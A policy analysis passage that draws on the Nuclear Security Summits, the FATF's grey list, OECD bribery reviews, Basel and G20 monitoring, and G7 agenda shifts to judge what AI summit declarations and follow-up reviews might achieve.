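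The closest parallel for a non-binding text is the World Health Organization's code on recruiting health workers from abroad. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* reports interviews with people involved in the subject in four rich countries. Eleven months after the code's adoption, most of them said it had led to no significant change in policy or regulation, and a second round of interviews after four years had the same result. The findings are based on opinions, and there was no comparison group. Still, people close to a policy usually have some reason to claim that it worked, so their scepticism is some evidence that it didn't.

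### What this means for AI declarations

The G7 aid study is the most encouraging for AI summits. Like aid ministries, ministries that fund AI have to choose among several worthy subjects, and a declaration could shift some money towards one of them, such as model testing or computing power for poorer countries. The shift might be no larger than the study's figure of about 1% for aid. The study does not suggest that a declaration would make a government restrain its own leading companies. Asking for that is much more like asking a government not to protect its industries in a recession.

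Promises of restraint also need to cover what could be done instead of the restricted activity. For example, if governments promised to have AI models tested before public release, a company could keep its most capable model for internal use and leave it untested. Everyone would have complied, but the risk would now come from internal use, where it is harder to see.

The success of trade treaties applies least to AI summits, because it depends on benefits that members can withhold from one another. Governments could create a similar incentive by sharing computing power or testing methods only with those that keep their promises.

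The aid study would be difficult to repeat for AI because it drew on 47 years of data, and there have been only four AI summits. Governments also volunteer to host AI summits instead of taking fixed turns, so a host has probably already planned to fund its favourite subject. Comparing signatories with other states will not help much either, now that so many have signed. A more informative test would be whether governments spend more on the subjects a declaration emphasises than on those it leaves out.

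Comparing behaviour with and without a summit promise requires records from before the declaration, which the trade researchers never had. Researchers can still collect such records before the Geneva summit in June 2027 by noting what each government has already budgeted for AI and which laws it has already drafted.

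## The Nuclear Security Summits: national pledges and their completion

The four Nuclear Security Summits, held between 2010 and 2016, dealt with a single dangerous technology and relied less on joint promises than the G7 and G20 do. Each leader announced what their own government would do, and most governments reported on their progress at the next summit. The series is a useful precedent for the AI summits because it has ended and left a fairly full record.

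In Prague in April 2009, President Barack Obama called for an effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years and proposed the first summit. He was worried that terrorists would get hold of the material. Making highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium takes a large industrial plant, but a group that stole enough of either might be able to build a crude bomb. HEU also fuelled research reactors in dozens of countries, and these reactors often had weak security. The usual remedy was to convert a reactor to low-enriched uranium, which does not work in a bomb, and ship the old fuel to the United States or Russia. Summits were held in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016, with between 47 and 53 countries attending each.

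### House gifts and gift baskets

Each summit produced a communiqué that all the participants had to accept. Cann, Davenport and Balza (2012), in *The Nuclear Security Summit*, did not try to score the first communiqué, because it set no measurable goals for individual countries and hedged its promises with phrases such as "as appropriate".

The American hosts also asked leaders to bring a "house gift", a specific step that their country would take or had recently taken. The White House's *Highlights of the National Commitments made at the Nuclear Security Summit* (2010) lists the gifts from the first summit. Ukraine would remove half of its HEU by the end of the year and all of it by the next summit. Belgium would give $300,000 to the nuclear security fund of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advises governments on protecting nuclear material. South Korea's list included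 hosting the 2012 summit.

House gifts were supposed to work by giving officials a deadline. *Descending From the Summit* (Tobey 2016) quotes Gary Samore, who managed the summits in Obama's first term, as saying that leaders wanted "some tangible achievements to display". Many projects were well advanced before the first summit but lacked final approval, mostly for bureaucratic reasons, and a leader's upcoming trip to Washington gave officials a good reason to approve them.

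From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges, called "gift baskets". *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016) reports that between three and 35 countries signed each one. A reluctant government could stay out but couldn't weaken the text for everyone else.

Reporting was looser. Officials proposed a common reporting form in November 2010 but dropped it when some governments objected (Cann 2012, *2010 Nuclear Security Summit National Commitment Implementation*). More than 90% of the participants submitted progress reports in 2012 and 2014, but each government chose what to include, so it could leave out whatever was going badly.

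### What the counts show

A year after the first summit, governments had completed about 60% of their national pledges and made notable progress on another 30%, according to the Arms Control Association's *Report on Status of NSS Commitments* (2011). By February 2012 they had completed about 80%. *Assessing the Nuclear Security Summit* (Davenport, 2012) gives the total as 67 pledges by 30 countries. Governments had completed more than 90% by the time leaders met in Seoul that March, according to a 2016 report by Cann and colleagues. To account for the rise of about seven pledges since February, governments may have hurried to finish them before the summit, or their progress reports may have revealed work that outsiders had missed.

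Governments seem to have completed later pledges more slowly. The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) counted more than 260 national pledges from the first three summits and reported that governments had carried out over three-quarters of them. The 2010 pledges had reached a higher completion rate in under two years, whereas even the newest pledges in the 2016 count were two years old.

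Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly (2018), in *The Nuclear Security Summits*, counted more than 935 commitments that 53 countries announced over the four summits, an average of 18 each. The Arms Control Association's press release for the study, *New Report Assesses the Impact of the Nuclear Security Summits* (2018), described these as "actions" that the summits had led states to take, but the study gives no completion rate. The White House's figures add up to only about 350 national pledges, so the larger total probably includes many smaller items from the progress reports, such as workshops and training courses.

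Most of these counts come from advocacy groups that wanted the summits to succeed, but the groups used public documents and showed their evidence for each country, so others could check it. Still, the 2010 list made governments' record look better than it was. Cann found some progress on every pledge except Kazakhstan's, which was only to consider opening a training centre. Belarus promised to return all its HEU to Russia before the Seoul summit, then broke the promise. This did not lower the completion rate, because Belarus had not attended the first summit and its promise was not on the list.

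Joint pledges are harder to judge. Cann, Davenport and Parker (2015), in *The Nuclear Security Summit*, reviewed 15 of them and concluded that those with clear deliverables, follow-up among the members and public reporting had done better than vague ones without a clear timetable. However, they did not score the pledges, and two of the most precise ones had run into difficulties. European producers of medical isotopes were going to miss a 2015 target for giving up HEU and needed until at least 2017, while a project to develop a new reactor fuel had technical problems. As with the G20 promises that contained dates, precision may have made delays easier to see.

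### Would governments have acted anyway?

Governments wrote their own pledges, so they could choose things they already intended to do. Some listed things they had already done. The United Kingdom's list for the April 2010 summit included ratifying a UN convention against nuclear terrorism, which it had ratified in September 2009. Finland's security review by foreign experts took place in June 2009, and Armenia passed its export control law that November. Chile shipped out the last of its highly enriched uranium in March 2010, and Egypt passed its nuclear law the same month.

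If governments kept 54 of the 67 pledges, removing these five leaves 49 kept out of 62, which lowers the completion rate only from 81% to 79%. The number of those 49 pledges that governments would have kept without a summit matters more.

The United States had been paying to secure nuclear material since the early 1990s. Tobey reports that 52 research reactors in 30 countries had switched to low-enriched fuel by the end of 2008. The summits did not speed up these conversions. Nine reactors converted between 2009 and 2014, compared with 18 in the previous five years, though more reactors closed and some of the remaining reactors were technically difficult to convert.

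The record on removing HEU is more favourable to the summits. Kutchesfahani and colleagues list 14 countries that got rid of their last HEU between the first summit and August 2017. Five of them (Serbia, Austria, Uzbekistan, Jamaica and Ghana) never took part in the summits, so taking part was clearly not necessary. The other nine were participants, and three of those finished in the month of a summit: Ukraine and Mexico in March 2012 and Argentina in April 2016. The three later summits fell in only four of the 78 months from April 2010 to September 2016, when Poland became the last of the nine to finish. If the nine dates had been random, the expected number in those four months would have been

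9 × 4 ÷ 78 ≈ 0.5

Three cases are few, but they suggest that the summits worked as deadlines. Ukraine promised in 2010 to finish removing its HEU by the Seoul summit, and it did. Without that deadline, the work might have dragged on, perhaps until Russia seized Crimea two years later. Japan's largest removal also followed the summit schedule. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* (2016) says that Japan promised in 2014 to give up more than 500 kilograms of HEU and plutonium from one research facility, and announced at the 2016 summit that the material had been removed.

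American money and diplomacy deserve some of the credit. The United States offered Ukraine help worth more than $60 million, including a new research facility. Writing ten years after the last summit, Laura Holgate, who led the American preparations, recalls in *The Nuclear Security Summits* that many pledges came after lobbying by American embassies and offers of technical help. Washington could have made such offers without a summit, though perhaps with less success and later than March 2012.

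One treaty allows a comparison that researchers could not make for the G20's promise on trade, because there are figures from before the summits for both participants and other states. In 2005, governments agreed to amend a convention on protecting nuclear material so that it would cover material in domestic use and storage as well as in international transport. The summits urged everyone to ratify the amendment. Comparing raw totals would be unfair to the participants, because most of them had ratified by 2018 and few were left to do so. A better measure is the yearly rate among states that had not yet ratified:

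rate = ln(states yet to ratify at the start ÷ states yet to ratify at the end) ÷ years

For participants after April 2010, the rate is ln(35 ÷ 5) ÷ 8.25 ≈ 0.24, or 24% a year. The table uses the ratification counts from Kutchesfahani and colleagues, and the totals for other states are approximate.

| | September 2005 to March 2010 | April 2010 to mid-2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Summit participants | 18 of 53 ratified (9% a year) | 30 of the remaining 35 (24% a year) |
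| Other parties to the original convention | 16 of about 103 (4% a year) | 52 of the remaining 87 or so (11% a year) |

Ratification sped up among both summit participants and other states. The participants' rate rose by more percentage points, but the other states' rate rose by a slightly larger factor, so the comparison is not clear evidence that the summits increased ratification. The comparison may understate the summits' effect, because participants also pressed for more ratifications and some other states may have ratified in response.

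The timing again suggests that the summit acted as a deadline. Azerbaijan, New Zealand and Pakistan all ratified the amendment in the weeks before the 2016 summit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Obama Hails Nuclear Security Milestone*. But leaders in Seoul had wanted the amendment in force by the end of 2014, and it took until May 2016. The United States promised in 2010 to ratify it and did so in July 2015. The summits probably sped up many steps that governments were already considering, but there is much less evidence that they produced steps nobody had planned.

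### After the last summit

The removals and the amended convention have lasted. The participants also tried to keep up the practice of making pledges. About 40 countries set up a contact group of senior officials, and leaders approved five action plans for bodies such as the IAEA and Interpol. American diplomats hoped that ministers would bring pledges to the IAEA's nuclear security meeting in December 2016, but few did. In a 2018 essay for Kutchesfahani and colleagues' report, Holgate wrote that working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had promised. At the 2024 ministerial meeting, governments could not agree on a final statement.

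Limiting the guest list made the summits manageable, but Matchett (2018) reports that excluded states later objected when anyone mentioned the summits at the IAEA in Vienna, and that several kept such references out of the agency's statements.

The end of the summits can't explain all of the decline, because the Nuclear Threat Initiative found that progress had already slowed in the last two years of the series. Weeks before the final meeting, Obama proposed cutting funds for international nuclear security work by 24%. Leaders were also getting tired of the subject. Belgium's representative, who had prepared four summits for four different Belgian leaders, said the drive had gone.

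Russia was the only country to decline its invitation to the 2016 summit. It accused the organisers of suppressing dissent and interfering in the IAEA's work, and said the agenda was exhausted. Relations with Washington had also collapsed after Russia used force in Ukraine, and the two countries' joint working group on nuclear security had stopped in 2014. Russia's absence was a serious loss. *A New Era for Nuclear Security* (Malin and Roth, 2016) estimates that Russia and the United States hold roughly 80% of the world's weapons-usable material. Holgate later described Russian efforts to undermine anything that looked like a legacy of the summits.

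### Conditions that AI summits lack

Some of what made the pledges work would be hard to reproduce for AI. Officials can weigh uranium and watch it leave the country, and replacing it is slow and expensive. Anyone with access to an AI model's files can copy them, so a government's report that it deleted a dangerous model is weak evidence that no copies remain.

The nuclear summits also had one committed sponsor for six years, the United States, which designed the process, lobbied for pledges and paid for much of the work. That made the series depend on Obama. His popularity attracted leaders in 2010, but his poor relationship with Vladimir Putin may have helped keep Russia away in 2016. The AI summits change hosts each time, which at least protects them from a quarrel with any one government. They also lack a standing agency like the IAEA, which already had security guidelines, technical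 staff and a fund that governments could pay into.

Nuclear security involved little commercial rivalry. Tobey points out that when a country guards its uranium better, it becomes somewhat safer even if no other country acts, and it loses no advantage by going first. Testing AI models is similar in this respect, but restraining leading AI companies is not, so a summit deadline is more likely to get a testing body funded than to produce limits on developers.

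Even the nuclear summits made little progress where countries were rivals. About 83% of weapons-usable material belongs to military programmes, and the summits dealt almost entirely with the rest. The Nuclear Threat Initiative suggested that countries with military stocks sign a joint statement stressing the need to secure them and describing what each was doing, but several refused.

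## Peer review, public lists and monitoring by international organisations

Governments completed most of their Nuclear Security Summit pledges without peer review, but they wrote their own progress reports. Several other bodies send outsiders to check what a government has done and then publish the findings. A G7 summit created the one with the strongest measured results, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF).

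### How the Financial Action Task Force reviews a country

G7 leaders created the FATF in Paris in 1989 to fight money laundering, which means disguising the proceeds of crime as honest income. In a talk about the book *The Bankers Blacklist*, the political scientist Julia Morse said that the United States had already made money laundering a crime and worried that its banks would lose business to countries that had not. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FATF took on terrorist financing as well. Its rules, like summit declarations, are not legally binding, but more than 200 jurisdictions have agreed to follow them.

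A review goes through six steps:

1. FATF members agree on a standard, currently 40 recommendations. One is that banks must verify who their customers are.
2. Experts from other countries and international organisations read a country's laws, then visit to see how officials and banks apply them.
3. The experts grade the country on each recommendation. They also grade it on 11 results, such as how well it investigates and prosecutes money laundering.
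4. The country comments on a draft, the members discuss it, and the FATF publishes the final report.
5. A country with too many failing grades gets time to improve. If it does too little, the FATF puts it on a public list and names the defects it has to fix.
6. The FATF removes the country after a visit confirms the reforms.

Most listed countries are on the "grey list". FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) defines these as countries that have promised to fix their defects by agreed dates. The "black list" contains only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list, and that the US Treasury told American banks to take the changes into account. The FATF also warned Vietnam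 that it would consider further steps if progress did not pick up by the next meeting, according to *International cooperation* by FIN-FSA, Finland's financial supervisor.

The FATF's founders did not plan to list countries. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do*, write that in 1991 members could not agree even to publish a list of countries with good systems. Members relied on peer review for about a decade. In 2000 and 2001 they blacklisted about two dozen countries, but the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) objected strongly, and by 2006 the list was empty. The present system dates from 2010.

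### New laws in listed countries

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) argued that the list works because international banks move money out of listed countries, and the cost pushes governments to change their laws. In the talk, Morse said that fewer than 10 countries had made terrorist financing a crime in 2001, about 20 had strong laws against it in 2009, and more than 100 did about six years later.

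Listed countries changed fastest. Almost all of them had a strong law within 60 months, compared with about 25% of countries that the FATF had not listed. Morse also said that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt such a law, which looks wrong at first, because 100% is only four times 25%. The figures do fit together if "eight times" refers to the rate at which countries pass laws in any given month. After 60 months, 75% of unlisted countries still had no strong law, so the share of listed countries without one should be about

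0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10

which means that about 90% would have passed one.

This comparison is much better than any available for the G7's and G20's promises on AI. None of the countries that the FATF later listed had a strong law in 2009, while about 20% of the others did, so one would have expected the listed countries to stay behind. The FATF also lists countries largely by their grades, which limits its freedom to pick those that were about to reform anyway. If some unlisted countries passed laws to avoid being listed next, the comparison understates the effect of listing. Other pressure on the listed countries, for example from American diplomats, may account for part of the gap, but it would have to be very large to explain all of it.

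Banks usually resist regulation, but in countries listed by the FATF they lobbied for it. Regulators require banks to check risky customers more closely and fine them heavily when they don't. By Morse's count, these fines came to almost $2 billion in 2021. The FATF's list gives banks an easy way to decide which countries are risky. Payments to and from a listed country then become slower and more expensive, so its banks ask their government to do what is needed to get off the list. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by migrant workers lobbied too. Governments complied fastest where cross-border banking mattered most. Putnam's theory of domestic bargaining would predict this, since the list gave supporters of compliance at home a stronger argument.

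### Do banks really punish listed countries?

The weakest part of Morse's account is the claim that money leaves listed countries. Case-Ruchala and Nance reran the analysis and found that it had dropped every observation with a missing figure, for instance on a country's debt. That left 10 of the 47 listed countries and 656 of 3,288 observations. When they included all 47 countries, which meant leaving out the control variables, they could no longer distinguish the effect of listing on bank deposits and debt from zero. They also found no effect on international holdings of shares and bonds.

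Newer research supports Morse. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, examined money flows around the dates on which the FATF published its decisions. They estimate that grey-listing reduces inflows by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with an annual output of $100 billion, that would be roughly $325–650 million less each quarter. After the FATF removes a country from the list, inflows recover only 40–70% of the loss. The losses fell mainly on emerging and developing economies and on countries that were more open to trade. Lagarda and Verastegui also cite a 2016 study of payment messages between banks, in which grey-listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments.

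Some money probably does leave, though less than officials fear. The fear alone may be enough to get laws passed, because a finance minister who expects banks to pull out will push a bill through parliament without waiting to see whether they do.

### Laws that governments pass and do not apply

The most serious objection to the FATF's record is that the laws may change little in practice. Much of the evidence for this objection comes from the FATF itself. FATF (2022) summarised the results of 120 country reviews.

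| What reviewers assessed | Share of countries |
|---|---|
| Adequate laws and regulations in 2012 | 36% |
| Adequate laws and regulations in 2022 | 76% |
| Adequate laws on revealing who owns companies | 52% |
| Substantially effective at revealing who owns companies | 9% |
| Effective supervision of banks and other businesses | 10% |
| Better than "moderate" at prevention by private businesses | 3% |

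The FATF credits its reviews for the rise from 36% to 76%, but says that many countries take a "tick box" approach and that most rarely prosecute money laundering. A government under threat of listing seems to pass a law because that is the quickest way off the list. Training investigators and taking powerful people to court cost more and take longer.

Some of the laws may still help. According to Morse, countries that adopt comprehensive laws on terrorist financing later have fewer and less deadly attacks. Morse stresses that this is only a correlation, because a government that is worried about terrorism will take other measures too. For money laundering, there isn't even good data on how much occurs.

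The FATF has started a new round of reviews that gives more weight to results. It published the first two reports in December 2025 and adopted those on Austria, Italy and Singapore in February 2026 (FATF, 2026). In a few years, these reports should show whether the threat of listing can get countries to prosecute offenders as well as pass laws.

The pressure has also done harm. Some banks found it simplest to leave poor or small countries altogether, and for a while no foreign bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. An effective follow-up mechanism can also make governments do things that are not worth doing. Morse points out that a country like Fiji has to adopt the full set of laws even though it may have little financial crime.

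### Foreign bribery: reviews without a list

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, runs reviews that embarrass governments without putting them on a list. Its 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention requires members to make bribing a foreign official a crime under their own laws. The convention is a treaty, but the group that reviews members cannot punish them. *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky, 2017) quotes the group's chair, Drago Kos, as saying that "we cannot literally force them to do anything".

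The reviews became tougher in stages. In Phase 1, from 1997, reviewers checked whether each country's law met the convention's requirements, and in Phase 2, from 2002, they checked whether officials were applying that law properly. In Phase 3, from 2010 to 2015, they looked at what governments had done about particular cases. Reviewers visited each country and published their findings, and no single government could block a report. In the report on Australia, they complained that 28 referrals to the federal police had led to prosecutions in only one case.

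Jensen and Malesky wanted to know whether companies bribed less as a result, which is hard to find out by asking them directly. In a survey of foreign companies in Vietnam, they gave each company a list of activities and asked only how many it had engaged in, so that its answer wouldn't reveal whether it had paid a bribe. Some companies, chosen at random, got a list that included paying a bribe, and the rest got the same list without that item. To use invented numbers, if the two groups' average answers were 2.25 and 2.00, the difference of 0.25 would mean that 25% of companies had paid bribes.

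They then compared the change in bribery after 2010 among companies from countries in the convention (mostly Japan and South Korea) with the change among companies from countries outside it (mostly Taiwan and Singapore). Researchers could not make this kind of before-and-after comparison for the G20's promise on trade.

Before Phase 3, companies from member countries were slightly more likely to pay bribes than companies from other countries. Afterwards, the share of them that paid bribes when registering in Vietnam fell by nearly 20 percentage points, while the share rose among companies from other countries. Jensen and Malesky could not draw a clear conclusion about bribes for government contracts.

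The fall came from a small group of companies whose home governments actively prosecuted foreign bribery. Among companies from the other member countries, bribery stayed about the same. Members of the convention opened 150 investigations in the four years after the Phase 3 timetable came out, up from 80 in the four years before. A handful of countries accounted for most of this activity, and more than half of the members did little or nothing. Every member faced the same reviews, so embarrassment alone was not enough to make most of them act. Some of the active members may have needed no encouragement. The United States had banned foreign bribery in 1977 and had pushed for the convention because its own companies were losing contracts to rivals that paid bribes.

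Bribery rose among other companies, possibly because their competitors had stopped paying bribes. If so, the convention moved some of the bribery instead of ending it, and comparing the two groups would make that shift look like a success. Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026) call this "leakage" and test for it in *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*.

Jensen and Malesky also mention research finding that countries placed on a public "watch list" for human trafficking became more likely to make trafficking a crime. It is an open question whether trafficking itself then fell, and the same is true of money laundering.

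### Bank rules after the 2008 crisis

G20 leaders relied on similar reviews to follow up their promises on banking. In 2009 they set up the Financial Stability Board, whose members agree to let officials from other countries examine how they supervise banks and markets. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, writes the rules on how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Since 2012, teams from the committee have compared each member's regulations with those rules, graded them on a four-point scale and published the results.

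Several governments amended their regulations during a review to get a better grade, which is unusually direct evidence of influence. But in 2014 the committee gave the European Union the second-lowest grade, and the EU kept one of the main causes, an exemption from a capital charge for many derivatives contracts with ordinary companies. European companies liked the exemption, and no bank or investor had much reason to punish the EU for it. The grades also cover only the written rules, so they could miss the kind of gap between law and practice that the FATF found.

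On the Toronto scale, compliance with G20 promises on financial regulation averages 76%, compared with 71% for all subjects. Kirton found average compliance of 74% across six subjects that each have a main international organisation, such as the World Trade Organization for trade. Without macroeconomic policy, which averages 81%, the average for the other five is 72%. Crime and corruption, which the FATF and the OECD review thoroughly, averages only 60%. These scores measure compliance with specific G20 promises, so they don't contradict the findings on laws and bribery, but they are not evidence that having an expert organisation is enough to raise compliance.

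### How the G20 checks its other promises

The G20's other monitoring arrangements are weaker. T20 Brasil, the group of think tanks that advised the G20 during Brazil's presidency, describes them as a collection of self-assessments, occasional peer reviews and reports by international organisations. For example, the World Trade Organization monitors the G20's promise not to raise trade barriers, but many members broke it anyway.

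The most ambitious attempt was the mutual assessment of economic policies, which leaders launched in Pittsburgh in 2009. Members described their plans, the IMF assessed whether those plans added up to "strong, sustainable and balanced" growth, and leaders discussed the result. But governments disagreed about what balanced growth required of each of them, so the IMF could describe the disagreement but could not determine who had broken a promise. Countries that export more than they import, for example, tend to think that other countries should spend less, while those other countries tend to think that the exporters should spend more.

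At the 2014 Brisbane summit, G20 leaders promised policies that would raise the group's GDP by at least 2% by 2018, beyond what existing policies would have produced. This is one of the few summit promises defined by the difference the summit would make, so judging whether leaders kept it depends on an economic model. G20 officials assessed progress for the 2015 and 2016 summits, and since 2017 the IMF has reported on growth.

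The promise to phase out "inefficient" fossil-fuel subsidies, which leaders have repeated since 2009, has a similar flaw. They never agreed on which subsidies are inefficient, and the United Kingdom, for example, has said it has none. Some members have let others review their subsidies, starting with China and the United States in 2016. But reviews are voluntary, and each government can choose which subsidies to include. The reviews can be informative, especially for finance ministries that have never added up what they spend, but they put no pressure on governments that don't volunteer. T20 Brasil suggests a promise that reviewers could check, such as ending subsidies for certain uses of coal within a year.

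A G20 working group on development has published yearly updates since 2013 and fuller reports every three years since 2016. In 2017 it began to cover promises from all parts of the G20 and added a process for members to learn from one another. In this system, the governments that made the promises also judge whether they kept them. T20 Brasil makes a similar complaint about the outside reviews, since G20 members fund or control most of the organisations that conduct them. It adds that the system has become fragmented and is less open to the public than leaders promised in Los Cabos in 2012. Although more reports are now published, it is not much easier to find out who broke a promise.

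### What the stronger cases have in common

The table compares these arrangements on five conditions and adds the AI summits.

| | Agreed standard | Outside reviewer | Published findings | Repeated rounds | Cost from a third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from banks |
| OECD anti-bribery reviews | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some, for companies named in reports |
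| Basel reviews | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little |
| G20 mutual assessment | Vague | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| G20 subsidy reviews | No | Yes, by invitation | Yes | Few | No |
| G20 development reports | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI summits | No | No | No | Planned once | No |

The AI summits come closest to meeting the condition on repeated rounds, because of the progress reports planned for Seoul. But selected governments would have reported on themselves, with no standard to measure them against. The Bletchley Park summit led to a regular scientific report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, which assesses the technology rather than governments. Some AI companies report on their own safety practices, but those reports don't show whether a government did what it promised.

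Six cases are too few to show which condition matters most. The FATF and the Basel Committee share the first four conditions, but the FATF got reluctant governments to do much more, so penalties from third parties seem important. However, the FATF has also had more influence over small countries, while the Basel Committee's difficult case was the EU, so size may explain some of the difference. American power is another possible explanation. The United States pushed hard for both the FATF and the bribery convention, and it might have got some of the same laws by pressing governments one at a time.

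The FATF also shows that a summit can have a large effect that a compliance score would miss. A year after the 1989 promise, the result was a small group of officials and a list of recommendations. The wave of new laws came more than twenty years later. If the G7 had refused, the United States would probably have found another way to spread its rules, but it is hard to believe it would have reached so many countries without a body of this kind.

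### Can anyone review a field without settled standards?

A sceptic could say that none of this applies to advanced AI, because reviewers have no standard to apply. Accountants and lawyers know what a bank's customer checks should look like, but researchers still disagree about how to test whether an AI model is dangerous.

The objection is partly right, as the G20's experience with "balanced" growth and "inefficient" subsidies shows. But the standards in the stronger cases were less settled than they now appear. The FATF wrote its first 40 recommendations within a year of its founding and has revised them several times. Officials still can't agree on what makes a country high-risk for money laundering, according to Morse, or on how to deal with cryptocurrencies. The FATF sets standards on cryptocurrencies even though some countries ban them and many don't regulate them at all.

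Reviewers also started with what was easy to check. The OECD group read the texts of laws for several years before it asked about prosecutions. Reviewers of AI policy could likewise start by asking whether a government has a body that tests advanced models, whether that body can see a model before its release, and whether companies must report serious accidents. Experts can answer these questions without agreeing on how dangerous any particular model is. The FATF's record suggests that many governments would set up an institute, but far fewer would give it the staff and legal powers to do the work.

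Slowness is a bigger difficulty. The FATF's new round of reviews will take nearly six years, and a judgement about a particular AI model would be out of date long before then. Reviewers would have to focus on institutions and powers, which change more slowly.

It would also be hard to find a third party to put pressure on states, as banks do for the FATF's list. Cloud providers, insurers or chip suppliers might charge more or refuse business after a bad review, but only if their own regulators held them responsible, as financial regulators do with banks. Even then, a public list might push a country that rents foreign computing power to pass a law on testing, but it would put much less pressure on the United States and China, because other countries depend on their companies for the most capable models. The FATF's list likewise works best on economies that depend on foreign banks, and the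 United States has never been on it, although Morse notes that American rules on trusts and real estate have helped people hide money.

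## How hosts change the agenda from one summit to the next

Each new host of an AI summit chooses a theme and drafts a text, so a promise from one summit can be missing from the next summit's text before anyone has checked whether governments kept it. The FATF, by contrast, can spend years on a round of reviews because its recommendations stay in place until the round ends.

### What a chair can do

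Most research on the power of hosts concerns the Council of the EU, where member governments negotiate laws. Every six months, a different country takes over the Council's presidency and chairs most of its meetings. *The Agenda-Shaping Powers of the EU Council Presidency* (Tallberg, 2003) argues that a presidency can add a subject to the agenda, change how much attention it gets or keep it off the agenda. Scholars had long dismissed the job as responsibility without power. Tallberg illustrated the argument mainly with the six presidencies from 1999 to 2001.

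Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, explains where a chair's power comes from. When dozens of governments negotiate over many subjects, someone has to decide what they discuss and in what order. Governments also hide what they would accept, because revealing it weakens their bargaining position, but they are more willing to tell the chair in private. The chair can then write a single draft that everyone can accept and, if several drafts would do, choose the one it prefers.

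The need for consensus limits a host's power to change the agenda. Suppose five governments are negotiating how much of a declaration should deal with severe risks from AI.

| Government | Share of the text it would accept |
|---|---|
| A | 0–30% |
| B | 10–50% |
| C | 20–60% |
| D | 20–70% |
| E | 25–80% |

The only shares all five would accept are between 25% and 30%, so a host who wants 60% has to settle for 30%. If A walks out, the range for the other four widens to 25–50%, and the host can get 50%. AI summit hosts can likewise publish a text without the governments that object to it, so they can choose between a stronger text and more signatures.

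Häge (2017), in *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency*, tried to measure how much presidencies matter. Häge took records of the meetings of the Council's working parties, the groups of officials who go through draft laws in detail, from 1995 to 2014. For each of 17 policy areas, Häge calculated its share of meeting time every month, removed the long-term trend and asked how much of the remaining variation followed changes of presidency:

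presidency's share = variation between presidencies ÷ total variation

The share attributed to the presidency was 37% for research and 29% for telecommunications, and it was above 10% in all but three areas. These figures may be too high, because the method would also attribute to a presidency the effects of an outside crisis that happened to last about six months. Häge therefore describes the method as better at disproving the presidency's influence than at proving it.

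The share was zero for environmental policy. A single working party handles all of the EU's domestic environmental business and by convention meets every week, so the presidency has little to decide. This is only one policy area, but it suggests that a standing group with a fixed timetable can protect a subject from a change of host.

Häge also cites a 2013 study of the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet. It found that holding the presidency made no overall difference to the agenda. Those meetings resemble AI summits more closely than working parties do. But an AI summit host has no permanent staff and no legislative programme to inherit, which gives it more freedom than an EU presidency and probably more influence over the agenda.

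### Canada's two G7 summits

Canada hosted the G7 in both 2018 and 2025, which allows a rough test of the host's influence on the agenda. Kirton counted the AI promises at each summit and classed 21 of the 24 (88%) from Charlevoix in 2018 as dealing with risks. Only eight of the 47 (17%) from Kananaskis in 2025 mentioned any risk.

The real change was probably smaller, because the 2018 count of promises about risk was generous. It includes all but three promises, but more than three on the Charlevoix list are about other goals, such as involving women in developing AI, encouraging investment and getting smaller companies to use the technology. In 2025, Kirton did not count a promise to encourage girls to study science and engineering as one about risk. The last column of the table applies a stricter rule to the promises Kirton lists, counting only those that mention AI's risks, safety, security,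 privacy, bias, misuse or human oversight.

| Summit | Host | AI promises | Mention a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | Canada | 24 | 12 of the 23 listed |
| Biarritz, 2019 | France | 1 | 0 |
| 2020 | United States | 0 | – |
| Cornwall, 2021 | United Kingdom | 1 | 0 |
| Elmau, 2022 | Germany | 0 | – |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | Japan | 6 | 1 |
| Apulia, 2024 | Italy | 25 | 7 |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Canada | 47 | 6 |

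By this rule the share fell from 52% to 13%, which is still a large drop.

Canada hosted two of these eight summits, and those two produced 71 of the 104 promises (68%), which suggests the influence of a host with a strong interest in AI. At Kananaskis, Canada also replaced the usual long communiqué with several short statements. The summit's texts totalled 6,132 words, compared with a G7 average of 19,936. The AI statement took up 1,804 of those words, a large share that is partly due to Canada's shorter treatment of other subjects.

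The host's identity can't explain why the theme changed, though. Canada had the same governing party in both years, and Donald Trump was president of the United States both times. Canada's new prime minister, Mark Carney, may have wanted a different emphasis. But the share of promises that mention a danger had already fallen to 28% at Apulia under an Italian host, so the mood among G7 governments had probably begun to change before Carney took office. By 2025 these governments were also competing for AI investment in a way they weren't in 2018. This suggests, although two summits are weak evidence, that the host had a lot of influence over how much leaders said about AI and less over what they were willing to say.

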